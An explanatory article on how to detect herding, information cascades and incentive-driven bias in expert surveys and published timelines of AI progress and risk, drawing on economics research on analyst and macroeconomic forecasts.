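# Detecting herding in expert forecasts of AI progress and risk

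## What agreement among AI forecasters can and cannot show

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern when AI will reach a stated level of ability and how likely it is to do serious harm. A forecast of the date is called a timeline. Surveys and panels gather hundreds or thousands of these forecasts, and journalists and policy analysts then quote the median, often with the number of experts beside it, as if each expert had reached an answer independently. That is less justified if the experts have been reading one another's work. Economists use the word herding for reporting a forecast closer to other people's forecasts than one's own information warrants, and they have long looked for it in forecasts of company earnings, inflation and growth. Reporting a forecast further from other people's than one's own information warrants is called anti-herding or exaggeration.

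AI forecasts come from three kinds of source. One-off surveys put a questionnaire to a large sample of researchers. The best-known, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a later round. Repeated panels go back to the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes scientists, economists, industry leaders and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other forecasting questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first wave in 2025 and the eighth in spring 2026. Finally, some individuals publish timelines under their own names, including Dario Amodei, the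 head of the AI company Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, revises its dates every few months, as in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### Four causes of agreement

Suppose two researchers both expect some milestone around 2040. One has spent years on robotics and the other on the supply of chips, and neither knows what the other thinks. Each has private information, meaning evidence or analysis that the other lacks. Their agreement is strong evidence because they would have to make two separate mistakes to both be wrong in the same direction, so it makes sense to count each forecast separately.

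Forecasters can also agree because they have all seen the same evidence. The research group METR measures how long a software task an AI system can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. LEAP's eighth wave was open from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which completed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success, up from a best of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Panelists who answered after May 8 could look up the new figure, so ten of them could have given the same forecast without seeing one another's answers. Evidence that all forecasters see is common information, and it should get full weight but be counted only once, however many people cite it. *Combining Overlapping Information* addresses this situation, in which experts' opinions are dependent because the experts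 share information.

Herding is different because forecasters have information of their own but hold part of it back. A researcher with good reasons to expect an early date may move their forecast towards the usual answer, perhaps to avoid looking foolish. The average then gives those reasons less weight. In the extreme case, an information cascade, people who see earlier choices rationally ignore their private information, so others learn nothing new from their choices.

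The last cause is a shared method or shared question wording. The AI Futures Project built its original timelines model on METR's measurements, so anyone who adopts that model also adopts its assumptions. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An outsider cannot tell how much of that shift came from separate judgments and how much from new data entering a shared model. Shared wording can also push the answers of people who have never met in the same direction. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents for the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) by given years, the 50% point was 34 years ahead. When they asked other respondents to name the years for given probabilities, it was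 17 years ahead.

Agreement among forecasters is as strong as their number suggests only when they have independent evidence. The other causes of agreement weaken it in different ways. When forecasters rely on the same information, such as a benchmark result, their agreement looks like more evidence than it is, but no information is lost and a reader can check the benchmark directly. When they herd, the average leaves out some of what they know individually. Shared question wording adds an error that no forecaster's evidence supports, and surveying more people does not remove it.

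One of the most common arguments about timelines is that agreement across independent methods strengthens the evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observing that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. The agreement does add some evidence, because a flaw specific to surveys would not affect a prediction market. But the methods are not fully independent, since Sarma and colleagues report that markets often shift quickly after a major model release, and survey respondents and modellers see those releases too. They also warn that companies' bold forecasts and spending can reinforce each other. The shared shift towards earlier dates is good evidence that recent AI systems impressed informed people, but weaker evidence that the methods reached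 the same date independently.

Disagreement among forecasters does not prove that they are independent. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), differences between experts account for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. Experts who simply copied one another would be unlikely to differ this much. But forecasts can vary widely and still be centred on the wrong value for a reason the experts all share.

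### Defining herding with a formula

Three numbers are enough to define herding exactly. E is the honest forecast: the forecaster's best estimate from everything he or she knows, including whatever it is reasonable to learn from other people's forecasts. C is the consensus, the mean or median of the others' published forecasts at that time. F is the forecast the person actually reports. Then:

F = E + k(C − E)

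The number k is the share of the distance from E to C that the forecaster moves before reporting. If k is zero, the report is honest. If k is positive, the forecaster is herding, and at k = 1 the report repeats the consensus. If k is negative, the forecaster is anti-herding, or moving away from the consensus.

Suppose a researcher honestly expects high-level machine intelligence in 2037 and knows that the 2023 survey gave 2047. A respondent could plausibly know this, since Grace explains in *FAQ* that the survey's invitations link to earlier rounds. The researcher reports 2042 if k = 0.5 and 2032 if k = −0.5. Similarly, someone who honestly sees a 15% chance of catastrophe and believes the usual answer is 5% reports 10% if k = 0.5.

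If a whole group behaves like this, the average report differs from the average honest forecast by k times the gap between C and that honest average. When the gap is zero, herding narrows the spread without changing the average, so the group looks more certain than it is. When new evidence has moved honest opinion and the published consensus has not caught up, herding pulls the average back toward the old consensus. In the example, a group whose honest average is 2037 would report 2042, five years late. An analyst who knew k and C could recover the honest forecasts using E = (F − kC) / (1 − k), as long as k is not exactly 1, which is a good reason to measure k rather than merely suspect herding.

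The sign of k is not obvious in advance. In *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers*, Zitzewitz found that stock analysts exaggerate their differences with the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4, although people often assume that they herd. Rearranging the formula gives F − C = (1 − k)(E − C), so the factor is 1 − k and k is about −1.4. An analyst who expects earnings ten cents above the consensus would report 24 cents above it, so the forecasts of a group of such analysts would vary more than their evidence does.

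There are two difficulties with k. First, only the forecaster can see E, so every test has to estimate it indirectly. Second, a good deal of copying can happen without any dishonesty. A researcher who has never thought about timelines may defer to the survey median, sincerely adopting it on trust. E then already equals C, so the formula cannot detect the copying, even though the extra answer adds no new evidence.

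### How many forecasts a large survey is worth

Deference, common information and shared wording also show up in forecasters' errors. If two forecasters rely on the same source and it is wrong, both will be wrong in the same direction. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective number of forecasts.

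A short derivation shows where it comes from. Let each of n forecasters make an error with the same variance, σ², and let r be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. One can then split every error into a part that all the forecasters share, with variance rσ², and a part peculiar to each, with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging shrinks the peculiar parts, because they partly cancel. It does nothing to the shared part. The variance of the average error is therefore

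rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m fully independent forecasts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of independent forecasters is n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. For the 2,778 respondents of the 2023 survey, r = 0.1 gives 2,778 / 278.7, or about 10. Even r = 0.02, a correlation most people would ignore, gives only about 49. These values of r are illustrations, not measurements.

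| Forecasters | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,714 | 48.6 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 2,778 | 49.1 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

The row for 1,714 shows the number of respondents who received and answered the question about high-level machine intelligence. Using this number instead of 2,778 hardly matters, because the effective number approaches 1/r as n grows. At r = 0.1, going from 100 respondents to 2,778 adds less than one independent forecast. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly when sources depend on one another. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) also addresses how much one more expert contributes when that expert's errors resemble those of the experts already consulted.

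It is plausible that r is above zero for AI timelines. Suppose a typical researcher's date is wrong by about 20 years. If 2,778 such errors were independent and did not lean early or late as a group, the average date would typically be wrong by four and a half months. Hardly anyone would claim that precision for a survey about the future of human work. With ten effective forecasts, the average would typically be wrong by a little over six years, which is easier to believe.

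A narrow confidence band around a survey's result shows that the survey has measured researchers' average opinion precisely. Grace and colleagues point out that their band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample was larger, not because respondents' predictions had converged. A narrow band does not show that the predicted date is accurate, because an error that all respondents share moves the whole band without changing its width.

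Measuring r requires forecasts with known outcomes, preferably many of them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three AI models from different companies on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three together worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites earlier work that found the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3 among members of human crowds. If that range held for AI researchers, even the largest survey would be worth between three and ten independent forecasts. But the range was measured on different people and questions, and r could be lower or higher when the subject is a technology several decades away.

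### What the correlation leaves open

Even a perfect measurement of r would not show whether anybody had copied. Suppose respondents' own errors are independent, but each respondent gives a quarter of the weight to one famous forecaster, whose error is as large as theirs and unrelated to it. The borrowed quarter contributes (1/4)², or 1/16, of the original variance, and the respondent's own three quarters contribute 9/16. The shared part is one tenth of the total, so r = 0.1. The result is the same if nobody has read anybody else's forecast but all the respondents have studied the same flawed benchmark, and its flaws account for a tenth of the variance in each person's error. In both cases, the 2,778 respondents are worth about ten independent ones. In the first case, borrowing makes each individual answer more accurate, since the total variance falls to 10/16 of what it was, but it makes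 the crowd's average less accurate.

Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts had moved towards the AI models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. This could reflect copying, but crowds also tend to move towards the truth as news comes in, and the models' answers leaned that way too. After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models, although the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

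In *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, Cohn and Juergens (2014) separated stock analysts' influence on each other's earnings forecasts from the effect of news that reaches several analysts at once. They estimated that for each cent by which one analyst's new forecast differs from another's latest, the other analyst moves 0.21 to 0.36 cents towards it. They found no support for the idea that career worries make analysts herd or anti-herd, so some of this movement may be ordinary learning from a colleague. A test for herding among AI forecasters also has to establish how much of their agreement comes from influence on each other and how much from shared evidence.

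## How people who reason well can end up copying one another

People can copy one another even when each of them reasons correctly and cares only about being right. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Before considering any tips, there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each of 100 diners also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Suppose 99 of the tips favour B, but the one diner with a tip for A arrives first and goes in. The second diner infers that tip from the choice. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% and picks A as well. She would have picked A with either tip, so her choice reveals nothing about hers. The third diner is therefore in the same position as she was and also picks A, as does everyone after him. All 100 people end up at A, even though their combined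 tips make it practically certain that B is better.

Every diner acts on an honest best guess based on what they can see, so k in the herding formula is zero for all of them. The harm falls on the people further back in the queue, who would have learned something if the second diner had followed her own tip. Banerjee calls this harm a herd externality.

### Yes or no, one person at a time

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, published a model that can be used to calculate how often copying leads people to the wrong answer. Suppose researchers are asked whether an AI milestone will arrive by 2035, and yes and no are equally likely at the outset. They announce their answers one at a time. Each has a private signal, meaning a piece of evidence that points to the right answer with probability p = 0.7,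 and the signals are independent of one another. Each researcher sees the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. Anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Suppose also that the right answer is yes.

Ann goes first and follows her signal. Bob can work out Ann's signal from her answer. If his own signal agrees with it, he repeats her answer, and if not, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. There are then three possibilities:

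- Both say yes. Ann's signal points to yes (0.7), and Bob either has a yes signal too (0.7) or has a no signal and a coin that lands on yes (0.3 × 0.5). The probability is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595.
- Both say no. By the same reasoning, the probability is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195.
- They disagree, with the remaining probability of 0.21.

Suppose Ann and Bob have both said yes, but Carol's signal points to no. Two yeses are about 3.05 times (0.595/0.195) as likely if the right answer is yes as if it is no. Carol's signal is about 2.33 times (0.7/0.3) as likely if the right answer is no as if it is yes. Taken together, the evidence favours yes by about 1.3 to 1, so she says yes, as she would have done with a yes signal. This is the start of an information cascade. Dan knows that Carol would have said yes whatever her signal, so he learns nothing from her answer and faces the same decision she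 did, as does everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob disagree, their answers cancel out and Carol starts afresh. The chance that no cascade has begun is 0.21 after two people, about 4% after four and 0.04% after ten. Almost every sequence therefore ends in a cascade, and the probability that it is the correct one is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

For p = 0.7 this is about 75%. The other 25% of sequences lock onto the wrong answer, however many people join them.

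The researchers would do much better by publishing their evidence. If three of them compared signals and went with the majority, they would be right 78% of the time, which beats a cascade of ten thousand people. With nine signals they would be right 90% of the time, and with 25 they would be right 98% of the time. A researcher working alone would be right 70% of the time, so watching everyone else's answers adds only about five percentage points out of a possible 30. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), shows that the gain from watching others in this model is always less than half of what is possible.

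The outcome also depends on who speaks first. If two yes signals come before two no signals, everybody says yes, but in the reverse order everybody says no. A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. If Ann's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Bob defers to Ann when their signals differ instead of tossing a coin. The whole line then depends on Ann's evidence alone and is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their review that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which reduces this kind of influence.

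### Why cascades break easily

In the example, ten thousand yeses carry no more evidence than the first two. If a public test result then points to no, and is exactly as informative as one researcher's private signal, the odds in favour of yes fall from 3.05 to about 1.3. A private no signal outweighs those odds, so the next researcher who has one says no. Answers start to reflect private evidence again, and the whole line may switch. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that even a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal can break a cascade. A sharp swing in opinion during a cascade is therefore a poor guide to how informative the news was.

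They suggest a village in New Mexico as a possible case. The share of its 84 growers who planted a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The growers may have abandoned the corn because of the taste alone, without copying one another. This is often hard to rule out in real examples, because an observer rarely knows what each person knew.

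Because cascades are fragile, public news can also correct mistaken ones. With p = 0.75 and no public news, the line has settled on the right answer by the thousandth person 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. Benchmarks and new models regularly provide such news for forecasts of what AI systems will do next year, so a mistaken cascade in those forecasts should not last long. News that bears directly on the chance of a catastrophe decades away is much scarcer, so a mistaken cascade about that risk could last longer.

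### What changes when people report a number

Ann and her colleagues could only say yes or no, but AI forecasters usually give a probability or a date. If Ann could give a probability, she would report 70% after a yes signal. Bob would then report 84% if his signal agreed with hers and 50% if it did not, so the others could infer his signal. If Carol followed his 84% with 70%, Dan could tell that her signal was no. Every signal would become public, and the latest forecast would reflect all of them. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their review that cascades do not occur when even a small change in a person's evidence changes what that person does. A strict cascade is therefore impossible among forecasters who report their exact beliefs and understand one another's reports.

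A fine scale keeps forecasts informative only if forecasters care about being close. People in Banerjee's formal model can choose any point on a line, but they still herd because only one point earns a reward and a near miss earns nothing. Someone whose own evidence favours a different point gains nothing by moving a little way towards it, so she copies two predecessors who agree exactly. A prize for naming the exact year of a milestone would have a similar effect.

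Honest and exact reports can still mislead a reader who averages them. Suppose ten forecasters publish a date in turn. Each has an independent estimate of the same quality, and each publishes the mean of all the estimates so far. The tenth forecast is as accurate as the mean of ten independent estimates. The average of the ten published forecasts is only as accurate as the mean of about 5.9, because the first person's estimate is part of all ten forecasts while the last person's is part of just one. With 100 forecasters, the last forecast is equivalent to 100 independent estimates and the average to about 51. The forecasters have learned all they could from one another, so the loss comes entirely from averaging their forecasts as if they were independent.

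### Rounded answers and public positions

Published forecasts are often coarser than the beliefs behind them. People round a probability to 5% or 10%, call a milestone "a decade away", or choose whether to sign an open letter. If a researcher's own evidence moves her from 10% to 12% and she still reports 10%, nobody else can learn from that evidence. Economists use the term "partial cascade" for cases where a person takes the same action for several different values of their private signal.

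The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues includes an example in which each person's private signal has a 0.7 chance of being correct. The truth is either 0 or 1, and people take turns choosing a number in that range, losing the square of its distance from the truth. If 0 and 1 are the only options, the first person follows her signal and expects to lose 0.3. If she can also choose 0.5, which amounts to saying "it could go either way", she does so whatever her signal, because her loss is then always 0.25. Her choice reveals nothing about her signal, so everyone after her also chooses 0.5 and nobody learns from anyone else. With five evenly spaced options, the typical distance from the truth falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

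A scale must be much finer to reveal weak evidence. For p = 0.51, Bikhchandani and colleagues find that 49 options do no better than three. The 49 options are about 2.1 percentage points apart, so a belief of 51% rounds to 50%, which hides the evidence completely. One researcher's evidence about a distant milestone may well be this weak.

Rounding does less damage in a large survey whose respondents start from different beliefs. If those beliefs are spread evenly and new evidence raises all of them by two points, about a fifth of respondents will move up to the next multiple of ten, so the average answer still rises by about two points. Rounding does the most damage when forecasters answer one after another and start from the same published figure.

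### Counting the same evidence twice

Carol could work out Bob's signal from his 84% only because she knew that he had seen Ann's forecast. If she does not know what Bob has read, his 84% could reflect strong evidence of his own or weaker evidence combined with Ann's. Unless forecasters list the forecasts they saw before making their own, readers have to guess how much of the evidence behind different forecasts is the same.

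The simplest guess is that earlier forecasts share no evidence. Eyster and Rabin have studied people who naively believe that others' actions reflect only their private signals, as Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Through Imitation*. The table shows the effect of this belief when the first two of five forecasters have "yes" signals and the other three have "no" signals, with p = 0.7 throughout. The careful forecasters count each signal once, while the naive forecasters treat every earlier probability as new, independent evidence.

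| Forecaster | Private signal | Careful report | Naive report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | yes | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | no | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | no | 50% | 97% |
| 5 | no | 30% | 99.9% |

By the fifth report, most of the evidence points to no, but the naive forecaster is almost certain the answer is yes. A reader who saw only the naive reports would see five people increasingly agree. These forecasters report their beliefs fully and on a fine scale, so exact reporting does not prevent double counting.

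The same mistake gives early forecasters too much influence over dates. Suppose each forecaster publishes the mean of their own estimate and all the dates published so far. Ann's estimate then makes up half of every later forecast, Bob's makes up a sixth of every forecast after his, and each later forecaster's share is smaller still. However many people forecast, the latest forecast is never worth more than about three and a half independent estimates.

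There is experimental evidence that people make this mistake. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that people tend to treat related pieces of information as independent, which is known as correlation neglect. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) ran a game in which four people answered at once in each round, after seeing the answers from earlier rounds. Everyone in round two has seen the same four answers from round one, so all four of their answers include that early evidence. A player in round three should correct for this repetition. If each answer is the sum of the evidence behind it, the total evidence from the first two rounds is the sum of the round-two answers minus three times the sum of the round-one answers. Agranov and colleagues report that players rarely made any such correction, and that they would have done much better by using only their own evidence.

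### When research no longer seems worth the effort

So far we have assumed that forecasters get their private evidence without effort. But building a model of AI progress can take weeks, and the benefit to the person who builds it shrinks as others publish. Suppose again that one researcher's estimate is typically wrong by 20 years and that errors are independent. Someone who averages ten published estimates will typically be wrong by about 6.3 years. Adding an eleventh estimate of the same quality would reduce that error by about three and a half months. With 100 published estimates, one more would reduce it by less than four days.

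A forecaster can then reasonably skip the research and repeat the published figure. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude in their review that if acquiring private signals takes even a little money or effort, people eventually stop acquiring them and no more information builds up. These people are the sincere deferrers for whom E already equals C. Reporting to the nearest decimal place cannot help, because they have no private evidence to report.

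Timing can make this worse. The review describes a model by Zhang in which people choose when to act and differ in how good their information is. The best-informed person has the least to gain from waiting and so acts first, and everyone else immediately copies that choice. A burst of matching forecasts soon after a respected one could therefore contain only one person's evidence.

AI forecasters publish their reasoning as well as their conclusions, which brings forecasting closer to the case in which everyone pools their signals. The AI Futures Project, for example, publishes its timelines model, and a reader who disputes one assumption can change it. But this helps only to the extent that the published reasoning is complete. The review shows that wrong cascades can last forever even if each person learns the private signal of the person immediately before, because evidence from further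 back is still lost.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the main difficulty with real examples, since the experimenter knows what every player has seen. Anderson and Holt (1997) were the first to document cascades this way, using undergraduates. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, followed a similar procedure with 55 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 54 students. A die roll selected one of two urns. Urn A held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B held the reverse, so the mark on a drawn ball matched the urn with probability 2/3. In groups of five or six, players took turns to draw a ball in private and then announce which urn they thought it came from. Each session had 15 rounds, with $1 at stake per guess for students and $4 for traders.

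The players made 1,647 decisions. In 441 of them, the evidence as a whole favoured going against the player's own ball. Players did so in 245 of those cases, or 56%, and 55 of those 245 choices were wrong. Cascades do form among real people, but much less reliably than the theory predicts. Students followed the others in 61% of the cases where they should have, and traders in 49%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

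A second version of the game tested whether players simply counted how many people favored each urn. Alevy and colleagues added four "a" balls to each urn. An "a" was then only 1.2 times as likely to come from urn A as from urn B, while a "b" was twice as likely to come from urn B, so one "b" outweighed up to three "a"s. When counting and correct reasoning led to the same answer, players chose it 81% of the time. When they conflicted, players chose correctly only 44% of the time. People make a similar mistake when they are impressed by the number of experts behind a forecast without asking how much evidence each one has.

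Experience helped in this version. When traders followed the others, they were wrong 8 times out of 66, compared with 25 out of 99 for students. Traders, unlike students, were more willing to follow when the earlier players had reasoned well in previous rounds. Traders also improved during a session, joining wrong cascades 13% of the time in the first three rounds and 2% in the last three. But they learned the right answer after every round. Someone who forecasts AI decades ahead gets no such feedback and has little chance to learn whom to follow.

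Across many experiments, people tend to trust their own evidence too much. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 of them and found that the average player goes against his or her own signal only when the odds that it is wrong exceed 2 to 1. A perfect reasoner would do so whenever the signal was more likely wrong than right. In a comment with the same title, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) reanalysed mostly the same data, covering 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the signals from the draws that happened to occur, whereas they used the true values, which the experimenters had told the players. Their figures are therefore more credible, and they show a smaller bias. Players switched once the chance that their signal was wrong reached 61%, instead of 68%, and followed others in 60% of the cases where they should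 have, instead of 44%.

Trusting one's own signal too much counts as anti-herding, even though it is a mistake rather than a strategy. The players lose money by doing it, but it can help those who come after them. If everyone in Bob's position followed their own signal instead of tossing a coin, cascades with p = 0.7 would be right 84% of the time instead of 75%. Overconfident forecasters can make a group better informed in the same way. Trusting one's own signal too much is consistent with the evidence on double counting, because people can give too little weight to one person's independent evidence and too much to several reports that share a source.

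Copying can also correct mistakes. Agranov and colleagues asked people in groups of eight to each guess an urn's majority colour over 20 rounds. Six of its ten balls were that colour, and each player received a new draw every round. Some groups saw everyone's draws, and others saw the draws and everyone's past guesses. A perfect reasoner would only need to count the draws, but players who also saw the guesses were correct about 5% more often. The benefit was clear when the count was close, with 79% of choices matching the leading colour, compared with 73% among players who saw only the draws. This is probably because people misread close evidence and other people's guesses correct some of their errors. There were only three sessions without visible guesses, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

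Agreement rose by about 10%, twice as much as accuracy. Similarly, AI researchers who study the same benchmark results may become more accurate by seeing how their colleagues interpret them, but their agreement may grow faster than their accuracy.

The study also compared groups of four and eight. When players could see everyone's draws and guesses, larger groups were more accurate. When they saw only their own draws and the others' guesses, they did better than people working alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four.

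## Rewards that pull forecasts together or push them apart

Cascade models assume that people want only to be right, but real forecasters also want to keep their jobs, win prizes or be quoted. Even those with good information may therefore gain by misreporting it. When they do, k in the herding formula is no longer zero. Economists have mainly studied two such motives. The wish to look competent usually makes k positive, and the wish to win a contest makes it negative.

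### Looking competent by agreeing

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who care about how skilled they appear. An example with invented numbers shows the logic. Ann and then Bob say whether an AI milestone will arrive by 2035, and yes and no are equally likely at the outset. Each has a 50% chance of being skilled, and neither knows whether they are. Skilled forecasters all notice the same evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Unskilled forecasters' evidence is no better than a coin toss. In 2035 an employer, who assumes that both answered honestly, estimates how likely Bob is to be skilled. If Ann said yes, the estimates are:

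| Bob's answer | Was Bob right? | Chance that Bob is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 64% |
| Yes | No | 53% |
| No | Yes | 47% |
| No | No | 20% |

Bob looks better if he is wrong along with Ann than if he is right alone. Two skilled forecasters would always agree, so disagreement proves that at least one of them is unskilled. If Ann says yes, Bob should therefore say yes too, even if he is certain that the answer is no. An employer who realises that Bob would copy Ann learns nothing from his yes and still gives him a 50% chance of being skilled. But if the employer takes a no to mean that Bob's evidence differed from Ann's, saying no lowers his chance of being skilled to at most 47%, so Bob does better by copying.

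This depends on skilled people making the same mistakes. If their evidence were independent, the employer would put the chance that Bob is skilled at 58% if he was right and 38% if he was wrong, whatever Ann had said. Bob would then give the answer he thought more likely. Shared mistakes are plausible in short-term AI forecasting, where competent people study the same benchmarks, but less so in forecasts of catastrophe, where they often start from different theories.

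Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, showed that stock analysts may stay close to existing expectations, or to other analysts' forecasts, when their own information justifies a bolder forecast, and that weak analysts do this more than strong ones. Suppose a company has an ordinary year 80% of the time and an exceptional one 20% of the time. A weak analyst, whose research is right 60% of the time, finds signs of an exceptional year. These signs raise the chance of an exceptional year only to 27%, so the analyst publishes the usual forecast, which still has a 73% chance of being right. For a strong analyst, whose research is right 90% of the time, the same signs raise the chance to 69%, which makes the bold forecast the better choice.

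Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, considered forecasters who want readers to think them well informed. Suppose the consensus for a milestone is 2047, a researcher's own evidence points to 2027, and the two deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 2037. If she publishes it, readers who expect honesty will infer that her evidence pointed to 2027, and will later judge her by how far 2027 was from the actual date. She expects the milestone around 2037, so she would rather they inferred that her evidence pointed there. They will if she publishes 2042, halfway between 2037 and the consensus, which makes k equal to 0.5.

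Readers who expect this will correct for it, which gives her a reason to move even closer to the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once readers fully understand the incentive, forecasts are no longer biased towards the consensus, but they are less precise. The researcher can credibly tell readers that her evidence points to an early date, but not exactly how early, so some of what she knows is lost, as with rounding.

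### Winning by standing apart

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied forecasters who gain publicity from being the most accurate in a given year. Suppose 20 economists all believe there is a 50% chance that growth will be 2%, a 25% chance that it will be 1% and a 25% chance that it will be 3%. Those who are right share publicity worth $100,000. If all 20 forecast 2%, each can expect $2,500. An economist who switches to 3% can expect $25,000, because nobody else would share the reward. No one gains by switching once ten economists forecast 2%, five forecast 1% and five forecast 3%, when each can expect $5,000.

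The forecasts then look like real disagreement, although all 20 economists believe the same thing. The formula gives no value for k here, because E equals C, but half of the economists still meet the definition of anti-herding. Laster and colleagues found some support for their model in published growth forecasts, where independent forecasters, who depend most on publicity, deviated most from the consensus.

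Ottaviani and Sørensen also analysed contests between people with private information. Suppose a researcher thinks a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving in the 2030s, 50% in the 2040s and 20% in the 2050s. Those who name the right decade split $1,000 equally. She expects 60 rivals to choose the 2040s and 20 to choose each of the other decades. Choosing the 2040s would earn her about $8 on average, the 2050s about $10 and the 2030s about $14. She therefore chooses the 2030s, even though she thinks the 2040s are more likely. Her private evidence favoured an early date, and the contest leads her to exaggerate it.

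Zitzewitz estimates that k is about −1.4 for stock analysts, and contest models also predict a negative k. But the sign can change with how forecasters are rewarded or punished. If an employer fires whoever makes the worst forecast and doesn't reward the best, it is safer to stay close to the other forecasts.

### Career evidence from analysts and economists

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, compared stock analysts' forecasts from 1983 to 1996 with what happened to their careers. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts and, at the same level of accuracy, after bold ones. They also stayed closer to the consensus, as the reputation models predict.

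In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) used *Business Week*'s annual surveys of economists from 1971 to 1992. As forecasters grew older and more established, their forecasts moved further from the consensus and became less accurate. Better private information would explain why the forecasts moved away from the consensus, but not why they became less accurate. Older economists may have had less to fear from standing out, although growing overconfidence would produce the same pattern.

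Both studies suggest that k falls as a career advances, though neither observed the honest forecasts directly. Cohn and Juergens later studied stock analysts and found no support for career worries as a cause of herding or anti-herding, which is a reason for caution. If the pattern holds among AI researchers, doctoral students may herd while famous professors exaggerate, and the two effects could offset each other, leaving an average k near zero.

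### Surveys, public timelines and company statements

In a large anonymous survey, nobody can praise or blame an individual for an answer. Neither reputation nor competition gives anyone a reason to misreport, so the predicted k is about zero. But respondents also have little reason to work hard on their answers, so noise and sincere deference may be more common.

LEAP pays its experts a flat fee of about $167 per survey. It also awards prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they report what they believe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* warns that large prizes for the top performers could still encourage more extreme forecasts. The predicted k for LEAP is therefore zero or slightly negative, depending on how the institute divides the prize money.

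People who publish timelines under their own names face both kinds of pressure. A newcomer may fear that an unusual date will look foolish, which makes k positive, while someone who depends on readers' attention may gain from one, which makes k negative. Alarming forecasts bring a similar reward. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) explain in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that forecasts get unusual attention after an extreme event, so people who always predict calamity can seem more accurate than skilled forecasters. When the consensus estimate of risk is low, this reward also makes k negative.

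Hoga and Lehmann argue that forecasters who prefer earlier rewards gain by overstating the chance that a milestone will arrive early. A correct forecast of 2029 earns credit in 2029, but a correct forecast of 2050 earns nothing until 2050. Suppose a milestone is certain to arrive within 20 years and is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period. The honest median is ten years away. For a forecaster who discounts future rewards by 5% a year, Hoga and Lehmann's formula gives 7.6 years as the best median to report.

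Impatience moves a forecaster's date earlier regardless of the consensus. This looks like anti-herding if their honest date is earlier than the consensus, and like herding if it is later. A whole group could also move earlier together without anyone copying.

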